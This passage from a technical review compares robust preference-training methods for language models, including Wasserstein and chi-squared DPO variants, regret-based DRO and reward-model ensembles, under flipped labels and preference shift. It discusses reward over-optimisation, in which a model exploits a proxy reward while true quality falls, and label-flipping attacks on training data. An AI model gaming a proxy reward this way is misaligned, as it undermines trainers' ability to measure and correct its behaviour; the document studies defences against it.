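| DPO | 86.87 | 82.93 | 88.75 | 86.91 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.81 | 82.24 | 84.16 | 82.87 |
| WDPO | 84.87 | 84.01 | 87.53 | 85.28 |
| TPO, label ball only | 85.64 | 83.28 | 89.75 | 87.40 |
| TPO, prompt ball only | 85.93 | 85.02 | 89.78 | 87.30 |
| TPO, all three balls | 86.95 | 85.44 | 90.57 | 88.25 |

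On Qwen, WDPO behaved as the theory predicts. It scored two points lower than DPO without a shift, but its score fell by only 0.9 points under preference shift, compared with 3.9 for DPO. On LLaMA, WDPO scored lower than DPO without a shift, and its score fell by more under preference shift. WDPO also beat DPO on Qwen and lost to it on LLaMA whether the researchers changed the mix of groups, the prompts, or everything at once. Under preference shift, the differences between WDPO and DPO are between two and three standard errors, which is weak evidence with three runs per method.

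Dr. DPO did worse than DPO in every column. That fits the earlier calculations, in which optimistic training did worst when the recorded labels were right. Here the labels are right because the classifier's scores fully determine them.

The row for the label ball gives the most direct test so far of whether such a ball helps when preferences change. The ball improved ranking accuracy over DPO by 0.35 points on Qwen and 0.49 on LLaMA, both less than 1.5 standard errors. But ranking accuracy hardly reflects the ball's main effect, which is to limit the model's confidence.

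The shift was also milder than the change of weights suggests. A purely angry text scores 0.2 under the training criterion and 0.8 under the test criterion, and a text with neither anger nor fear scores 0 under both. If the best of eight texts is angry and the worst is, say, cheerful, both criteria favour the angry one. Only a pair of one angry and one fearful text changes its label, and a fearful text will rarely be the worst of eight. This probably explains why DPO lost only two to four points. The test for changed prompts was even milder, replacing at most one word per prompt with a synonym, from a list of six common words.

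Most of TPO's advantage on Qwen came from the prompt ball, but the experiment used a very simple version of it. The search took a single gradient step from the recorded embedding, where the quadratic penalty has zero slope and so had no effect on the step. Accuracy improved as the prompt radius increased from very small values and then levelled off, as one would expect if a single short step soon no longer reaches the edge of the ball. The gain may therefore come from training on slightly perturbed inputs, with little contribution from the Wasserstein ball itself.

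TPO also had more settings to tune than the methods it was compared with. Its published search ranges allow 640 combinations, while WDPO has a single robustness parameter. But the researchers chose all settings on data without shift, so they did not fit TPO to the test conditions.

In *TPO*, the method's advantage over DPO was larger for the two 3B models. Under preference shift, Qwen2.5-3B ranked 80.14% of pairs correctly with TPO and 73.97% with DPO. But even without shift, it reached only 78.60% with DPO, eight points less than the Qwen model a sixth of its size. The training settings probably did not suit the larger model, and TPO may have compensated for this. *TPO* reports no WDPO run at this size.

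WDPO's gain in instruction following did not replicate either. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, WDPO scored 47.9% and DPO scored 51.3%. WDPO's average over the six benchmarks was 28.0%, against 28.3% for DPO, 28.8% for TPO and 29.0% for Dr. DPO. On the 8B model, TPO's instruction-following score was 77.6% at a label radius of 0, 79.6% at 0.005 and 77.5% at 0.01. Radii this small still allow the model to be 99% confident, so the higher score at 0.005 is probably due to chance.

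In a timing test on the 1B model, adding the prompt search to TPO lengthened training by about ten minutes, and adding the label ball lengthened it by about one minute.

Sahu and Wells also tested DRO-REBEL on an emotion-based preference shift. The Wasserstein version of their method learns from fixed reward scores rather than labels, so a gain on such a test is evidence about how the method handles a changed criterion, not how it handles wrong labels.

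### Flipped training labels

To test corruption before training, *TPO* reverses between 10% and 40% of the training labels in the emotion dataset and keeps the test labels clean. The experiment uses LLaMA-3.2-1B and switches off the prompt and group balls, leaving only the label ball, with a radius of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 around each label. The paper shows the accuracies only in a graph and describes the order of the methods in words.

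When the flips were random, rDPO, which corrects for label noise, did best. The label-only ball generally beat DPO and was about as good as Dr. DPO. rDPO did best even though the researchers tried no assumed flip rate above 0.2. At a true rate of 0.4, it should subtract twice the margin from the loss, but with an assumed rate of 0.2 it subtracts only a third of the margin.

In the other attack, the researchers flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest differences in score. Dr. DPO did well when they flipped few labels, but the label-only ball beat all the other methods when they flipped more. This is the best published result for a Wasserstein ball against wrong labels. It is surprising because the ball does not reduce the influence of a label that the model contradicts.

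A likely explanation is that the model no longer contradicts these labels. If an attacker reverses the clearest 40% of pairs, the strongest pattern in the data is wrong and the model learns it quickly. Its margins on the reversed pairs then become positive, and the ball starts to limit them. With a radius of 0.2, a pair stops influencing training once its margin reaches 1.39, whereas in ordinary training it would still have a weight of 0.20. That leaves more influence to the remaining pairs, which are less clear-cut but correctly labelled. Dr. DPO would do the opposite, since it reduces the weight of pairs that disagree with what the model has learned. According to *TPO*, the penalty on large margins may help by reducing overconfidence, which fits this explanation. Nobody has tested the explanation by tracking the margins during training.

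If this explanation is right, label smoothing should work about as well, because its loss is identical for positive margins. *TPO* does not compare against label smoothing, so its results cannot show that the Wasserstein ball improves on the older method. *TPO* also tunes every method on a clean validation set, which most people with unreliable labels don't have.

### What the chi-squared ball did

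*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* tests DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback with Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. A reward model supplied the true preference rate for each pair, and the researchers mixed in a share $\alpha$ of the opposite preference before training. The table shows how often the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the dataset's preferred answer.

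| Method | No noise | $\alpha=0.3$ | $\alpha=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.80% | 28.23% | 21.77% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.40% | 29.14% | 21.36% |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.008 | 32.56% | 27.76% | 22.02% |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.03 | 31.31% | 27.70% | 23.21% |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.1 | 27.20% | 27.04% | 24.06% |

According to the paper's text, DPO-PRO "outperforms the baselines across all noise levels" on measures based on the reward model. But in the paper's table, every version of DPO-PRO had a lower win rate and average reward than DPO and Dr. DPO at $\alpha=0.3$. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, DPO-PRO did worse than both baselines at $\alpha=0.3$ and also without noise.

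DPO-PRO does lead at $\alpha=0.6$, but this condition is strange because more than half of each preference is reversed. A true rate of 90% becomes a recorded rate of 42%, so a model that learns from these data learns to prefer the worse answer. The recorded rates all lie between 40% and 60%, and with a radius of 0.1 the chi-squared ball around each of them includes 50%. The best margin is then zero on every pair, which is where DPO training starts. In theory, DPO-PRO leads here because it leaves the model's preferences unchanged. The paper gives no score for the model before preference training, so it is unclear how much of the lead this explains.

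A label-only Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 around the same rates would also include 50% every time and have the same effect. This caution is useful if the labels are wrong more often than right. At $\alpha=0.3$, where the majority preference is still correct, the largest radius treats every pair with a true rate between about 12% and 88% as a tie, which discards much of the information in the labels. The best radius also depends on the amount of noise, which a trainer would not know. The smallest radius did best without noise, and the largest did best at $\alpha=0.6$.

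The Dr. DPO loss in the appendix of the DPO-PRO paper has the opposite sign from the one given by Wu and colleagues. As printed, the formula gives more weight to pairs with a high loss, as KLDPO does. If the code follows the formula, the experiment used for the comparison with Dr. DPO did not test Dr. DPO.

In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned an 8B Llama 3 model to write reward functions for a maternal health programme in India, which must decide whom its health workers phone. A language-model judge both labelled the training pairs and evaluated the results. Without noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons against the training data, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. At $\alpha=0.3$ the order reversed, and DPO won 45.0%, Dr. DPO 54.8% and DPO-PRO 63.9%. It is hard to see why corrupting the preferences should improve DPO-PRO by almost 29 points. Its radius was the same in both conditions,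 so the results probably vary a lot between runs, and the paper reports no error bars.

### Errors that depend on the answers

Real annotators make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* simulates this by choosing which labels to flip based on features of the answers, such as their length. It tests label smoothing (cDPO), the closest available stand-in for a label-only ball, but no Wasserstein method. The table shows results for Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback. Accuracy is the percentage of clean test pairs ranked correctly. The win rate compares the trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training, as judged by another language model. FA-DPO is the paper's own method, which estimates a flip probability for each pair.

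| Method | Accuracy, 0% flipped | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, 0% flipped | Win rate, 20% flipped | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 | 67.0 | 56.4 | 64.4 |
| Label smoothing | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 | 66.7 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| rDPO | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 66.9 | 66.9 | 69.8 |

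At 40%, rDPO fell below ordinary DPO and ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly. Its correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but here the errors followed a pattern. rDPO's success with random flips in *TPO* therefore doesn't seem a good enough reason to use it on human labels without checking where the errors are.

Label smoothing hardly changed the accuracy, but at a flip rate of 20% it raised the win rate by almost ten points. The contrast was greater on a second dataset, HH Golden. With 20% of labels flipped, DPO ranked 83.5% of pairs correctly and label smoothing 82.5%, but their win rates were 30.0% and 62.3%. DPO had made the model's writing much worse than it was before training. A label-only Wasserstein ball might well have a similar benefit, which *TPO*'s accuracy measure would not detect.

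The benefit was much smaller in larger models. With 20% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, label smoothing raised the win rate from 62.9% to 64.5% for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 45.8% to 47.8% for Mistral-7B. With 40% flipped, it made no difference for LLaMA and slightly lowered the win rate for Mistral. Results from a 1B model may therefore overstate how much limiting confidence helps a larger one.

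In its own evaluation, FA-DPO ranked 98.8% of pairs correctly on HH Golden with 40% of the labels flipped, but the simulated errors were probably easier to predict than human ones. The simulation reversed a label whenever a logistic formula exceeded a fixed threshold, and FA-DPO also fits a logistic formula. Even when the researchers limited FA-DPO to length features to make the task harder, its estimates correlated at 0.94 with the true flip probabilities.

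### What nobody has tested

In all the WDPO, TPO and DPO-PRO experiments, a model supplied the labels. The DPO-PRO paper describes UltraFeedback as human annotations, but the published paper on the dataset has "AI feedback" in its title, and the experiment replaced the dataset's labels with a reward model's preferences anyway. Each experiment also used a single scoring rule as the ground truth. That makes the damage from a flipped label easy to measure, but it leaves out sincere disagreement, which is the hardest case for any method that has to decide whether a dissenting label is a mistake.

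The largest model used to test a label-only ball against flipped labels had 1 billion parameters. That test also used very short texts and a dataset from which the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal scores, the pairs on which people make most of their mistakes.

A better test would be fairly easy to run, because MultiPref and HelpSteer2 contain several people's votes on the same pair. A researcher could train on one randomly chosen vote per pair, which would include both real slips and real disagreement, and evaluate the model on other people's votes. The comparison should include label smoothing and DPO with early stopping, because either might provide the same benefit as the Wasserstein ball with less computation. It should also measure the loss on the held-out votes and the quality of the written answers, because ranking accuracy alone can miss effects on both. To separate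 slips from disagreement, some of the original annotators would have to judge their pairs again.

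## Putting the ball around a learned reward

A developer who trains a separate reward model can fit it to the unchanged labels in the ordinary way, then allow for errors in its scores when training the language model on them. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* treats reward errors as a separate problem from shifted preferences, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour even when the preference data are clean. A ball around the scores can cover errors from wrong labels, too little data or the reward model's own limits, and the developer does not have to know which of these caused them.

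### Reward over-optimisation

Reward over-optimisation occurs when a language model's scores from the reward model keep rising while the true quality of its answers falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that training usually improves true quality for a while before the decline begins. Researchers often study this with a large "gold" reward model that stands in for people. The gold model labels the pairs of answers used to train a smaller "proxy" reward model, and later judges the language model's answers. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who introduced this set-up in 2023, found that the gold score first rises with the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, and then declines.

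Part of the cause is that the reward model learns from the starting model's answers, while the model being trained writes increasingly different ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that standard RLHF may therefore miss the best model even with unlimited data.

One remedy is to limit how far the language model may drift. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit from a simplified model in which the achievable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The permitted drift should then grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 12%. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons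 well. The fit was only slightly looser when labels were drawn at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them, although such reversals mostly affect pairs with similar rewards.

### From a ball to a limit on the average scores

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) changes the objective instead of limiting the drift. For one prompt, the learned scores of all possible answers form a vector $\hat r$. Users may score the answers differently, so the true scores are a distribution over such vectors. The transport cost is the distance between two vectors, and the ball contains every distribution whose distance from the learned one is at most the budget $\delta$.

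This ball reduces to something much simpler, in two steps:

1. The expected reward of a language model is linear in the scores, so it depends only on the average reward vector.
2. Transporting a distribution by at most $\delta$ moves its average by at most $\delta$. Conversely, shifting every vector by the same amount reaches any average within that distance.

The opponent can therefore choose any average score vector $\hat r+\Delta$ with $\|\Delta\|\le\delta$, and nothing else about the distribution matters. The method treats an answer that half the users score 2 and half score 0 the same as one that everybody scores 1. It allows for errors in the average score but does not protect a minority whose preferences the average hides.

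The training algorithm uses the $\ell_1$ norm, in which the budget limits the sum of the absolute errors over all answers to a prompt.

### Worst-case value or worst-case regret

Standard DRO looks for the answer probabilities $\pi$ with the highest worst-case value. With the $\ell_1$ norm, the opponent does the most damage by spending the whole budget on lowering the score of the likeliest answer, which gives

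$$\max_\pi\Big\{\langle\pi,\hat r\rangle-\delta\max_i\pi_i\Big\}.$$

Wang, Liu and Blanchet minimise the worst-case regret instead. Regret is how much reward the model loses compared with always giving the answer that is best under the true scores. The opponent now does the most damage by picking one answer and *raising* its score by the whole budget, so that the model regrets not giving it more often:

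$$\min_\pi\Big\{\delta+\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\big)-\langle\pi,\hat r\rangle\Big\}.$$

A made-up example, not from the paper, shows the difference. Three answers, A, B and C, have learned scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and the budget is 0.5.

Some even split of the probability among the top one, two or three answers always maximises the worst-case value, so there are only three cases to check. Always giving A has a worst-case value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Splitting evenly between A and B gives 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, and splitting among all three gives 0.6 − 0.17 = 0.43. The best probabilities are therefore 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A gets no extra probability for its higher score, and the solution would be the same if B had scored 0.51 or 0.99.

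For worst-case regret, C scores too low to matter. Let $p$ be the probability of B, so that A has $1-p$.

- If the opponent raises A's score to 1.5, the model earns $1.5-0.7p$ and its regret is $0.7p$.
- If the opponent raises B's score to 1.3, the model earns $1+0.3p$ and its regret is $0.3-0.3p$.

The larger of these is smallest where they are equal, at $p=0.3$. The best probabilities are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the worst-case regret is 0.21.

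| Probabilities for A, B, C | Expected learned score | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (no ball) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 (best worst-case value) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 (best worst-case regret) | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Standard DRO has higher regret here than using no ball. Switching from standard DRO to the regret solution worsens the worst-case value by 0.06 but reduces regret by 0.14. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, found the same pattern in a stock-keeping example, where regret fell by much more than worst-case performance worsened.

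The regret solution also changes more gradually with the budget. At a budget of 0.25, it gives A 90% and B 10%, while standard DRO has already jumped to an even split. At a budget of 3, it gives A 47%, B 40% and C 13%, while standard DRO gives each answer a third.

### When less pessimism is better

Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that if the reward model ranks all answers correctly, the regret solution has at least as high a true reward as standard DRO. In that case, however, always giving the top-ranked answer does at least as well as either, so the theorem shows an advantage for the milder hedge only where no hedge is needed. Suppose instead that B's true score is 1.3. Always giving A then earns 1.00, the regret solution 1.09 and standard DRO 1.15, so the order reverses.

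With enough votes, random label flips at a rate below one half do not change which of two answers scores higher, so hedging against them is of little use if the language model only has to find the best answer. Hedging may help against a systematic bias, which can make the wrong answer score higher.

Which objective is more cautious also depends on the norm. Suppose each score may be off by up to $\delta$ independently, which corresponds to an $\ell_\infty$ ball. The worst case then lowers every score by $\delta$, whatever the model does, so standard DRO always gives the top answer. The regret objective still hedges, exactly as it does with twice the budget in the $\ell_1$ case. In the three-answer example, with each error limited to 0.25, standard DRO gives the answers probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, while the regret objective gives them 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The criticism that standard DRO is too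 pessimistic therefore holds for the $\ell_1$ ball, but not for balls over rewards in general.

In the earlier example, 74% of recorded votes favour A and a label-only ball allows any rate from 54% to 94%. Minimising the worst-case regret in logistic loss gives A a 76% chance (a hand calculation, not a published result), close to the 74% from ordinary training and far from the 54% from standard DRO. If the true rate is 90%, the expected loss is 0.39, compared with 0.63 for standard DRO. Standard DRO does better if the true rate is 60%, with a loss of 0.68 compared with 0.74.

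When votes are nearly even, no model can avoid some loss. Standard DRO includes this loss in its objective, whereas regret subtracts it. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026) cites Agarwal and Zhang's more general result that DRO can incur larger regret when the unavoidable loss differs between distributions.

### A bonus for neglected answers

A language model can write far too many different answers to list them all, so the practical algorithm works with samples. It builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which draws several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The regret version changes only the scores:

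1. Draw 16 answers to a prompt and score them with the reward model.
2. Add a bonus to high-scoring answers that the language model rarely gives.
3. Compare the new scores within the group and update the model as in GRPO.

The bonus comes from the term $\max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)$ in the objective. Making the answer that attains this maximum more likely lowers the term at a rate of $\delta$, so that answer should get a bonus of $\delta$. The "hard" variant gives the whole bonus to one sampled answer. The "soft" variant spreads it, with

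$$\text{bonus}_i=\delta\,\frac{e^{(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\hat r_j-\delta\pi_j)/\tau}},$$

where a higher temperature $\tau$ spreads it more evenly. The bonus carries a risk, because a rare answer with an inflated score is just what over-optimisation exploits, and the bonus makes it more attractive.

The hard variant also discards most of the information in the reward model's scores. The default budget is 40, much larger than the few points by which scores typically differ. After GRPO rescales the group, the chosen answer has an advantage of about 3.9 and the other 15 have about −0.3 each, almost regardless of how good they are.

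The soft variant has the opposite problem. To estimate the sum from samples, it divides each answer's weight by its probability relative to the rest of the group, so one very unlikely answer can dominate the sum. If all 16 answers have the same score and are equally likely, each gets a bonus of 2.5. If one is $e^{10}$ times less likely than the others, every bonus falls below 0.002. A difference in probability of about 10% per token produces that gap in likelihood over 100 tokens. If the code follows the published formula, the soft variant may therefore often be almost identical to GRPO.

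### A budget that grows with drift

The reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from, so its errors should grow as the language model drifts. Wang, Liu and Blanchet support this with an inequality. Let $h(y)$ be the size of the reward model's error on an answer $y$, $\pi$ the current model and $\pi_0$ the reference model. For any $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[h]\le\frac1\lambda\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\log\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big).$$

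The last term does not change during training, and the trainer can estimate the KL term from samples. They therefore set the budget to

$$\delta=\delta_0+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The inequality is only an upper bound, so the actual error need not grow in proportion to the drift. The KL term here sets the size of the budget, whereas in standard RLHF it penalises drift directly.

The paper proposes choosing the starting budget $\delta_0$ by comparing the proxy's scores with those of a stronger reward model on a small pilot sample. The experiments in the appendix omit $\delta_0$ and set the budget to 10 times the KL estimate, averaged over the last 20 updates, so training starts as plain GRPO.

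### What the experiment shows about pessimism

The main experiment trains Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on prompts from Anthropic-HH. The proxy reward model has 184 million parameters, and a larger reward model is the gold standard. Each method ran with five random seeds. The table gives each method's highest gold score, as an improvement over the starting model. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an older standard algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards.

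| Method | Peak gold score | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, soft bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Regret, hard bonus | 1.17 | 29.1 |
| Five reward models, penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Five reward models, average score | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| Standard DRO | 0.79 | 33.3 |

Standard DRO came last, behind even the unprotected methods, which supports the view that guarding the absolute score with an $\ell_1$ ball is too pessimistic when the reward model is fairly good. But the 0.64 gap between standard DRO and the best regret version reflects more than the switch to regret, because that version also has a soft bonus and a growing budget. The hard regret version, which is closer to a direct comparison, beat standard DRO by 0.38 but still lost to GRPO, so replacing value with regret was not enough to make the ball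 worthwhile.

The lead over GRPO is 0.16, and the published peaks have no standard deviations. GRPO and PPO also ran without the KL penalty that usually restrains them. The five reward models in the two ensembles started from smaller networks than the proxy that the other methods used, which may explain why the ensembles did so badly. Wang, Liu and Blanchet used the gold model to tune the settings, much as *TPO* relied on clean validation labels, but they never updated the language model on gold scores.

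The experiment tests errors in the reward model, not a controlled rate of flipped labels. According to the appendix, the researchers fine-tuned the proxy on 20,000 pairs, always labelling the answer with the higher gold score as better. The proxy still disagreed with the gold model on 14.3% of 5,000 held-out pairs because it had learned the gold model's preferences imperfectly.

Two further experiments varied the quality of the proxy. Without the fine-tuning, it disagreed with the gold model on 26.4% of pairs, and over-optimisation was more severe. With a larger proxy that disagreed on only 4.8%, the methods performed similarly by the end. These rates measure the proxy's disagreement with the gold model, not the share of training labels that were flipped. A reward model trained on randomly flipped labels may still rank most pairs correctly, and even one trained on perfect labels may make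 systematic mistakes on unfamiliar answers. A direct test of label corruption would flip a quarter of the 20,000 labels before fine-tuning the proxy and leave everything else unchanged.

### Pessimism where reward models disagree

Coste and colleagues ran such a test with a different method. They flipped 25% of the labels, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and combined their scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and a gold model with 7 billion scored its answers.

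In tests that picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 sampled answers, using five reward models instead of one improved the final gold score by up to about 75%, and by about 30% with clean labels. With flipped labels, averaging their scores still led to over-optimisation, but the two pessimistic rules did not. In PPO training, the pessimistic rules prevented over-optimisation with a KL penalty of only 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

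Pessimism about value can therefore help with wrong labels. These rules probably differ from standard DRO in that they lower a score only where the reward models disagree, while the $\ell_1$ ball penalises the most likely answer however reliable its score is.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are limits or approximations of a single formula. It replaces the score with the worst average over distributions near the one the reward models give, with a penalty for KL divergence:

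$$\tilde r=-b\,\log\Big(\text{average of }e^{-r/b}\Big).$$

The formula gives the average score when $b$ is large and the minimum when $b$ is very small. In between, it gives roughly the average minus the variance divided by $2b$. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 1 and two score it at 0. With $b=0.5$, the formula gives 0.59 and the approximation 0.64. With $b=0.05$, the formula gives 0.08, but the approximation gives −0.8, which is lower than any of the ten scores. A strong penalty for disagreement can therefore push the score below the worst case it is meant to represent.

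The exact formula uses KL divergence, so it can only reweight scores that some reward model has given. If annotators consistently favoured long answers, all ten reward models would probably overrate them, and the formula would apply no penalty because the models agreed. A Wasserstein ball allows for an error that all the reward models share, but it does not help the trainer find which answers are affected.
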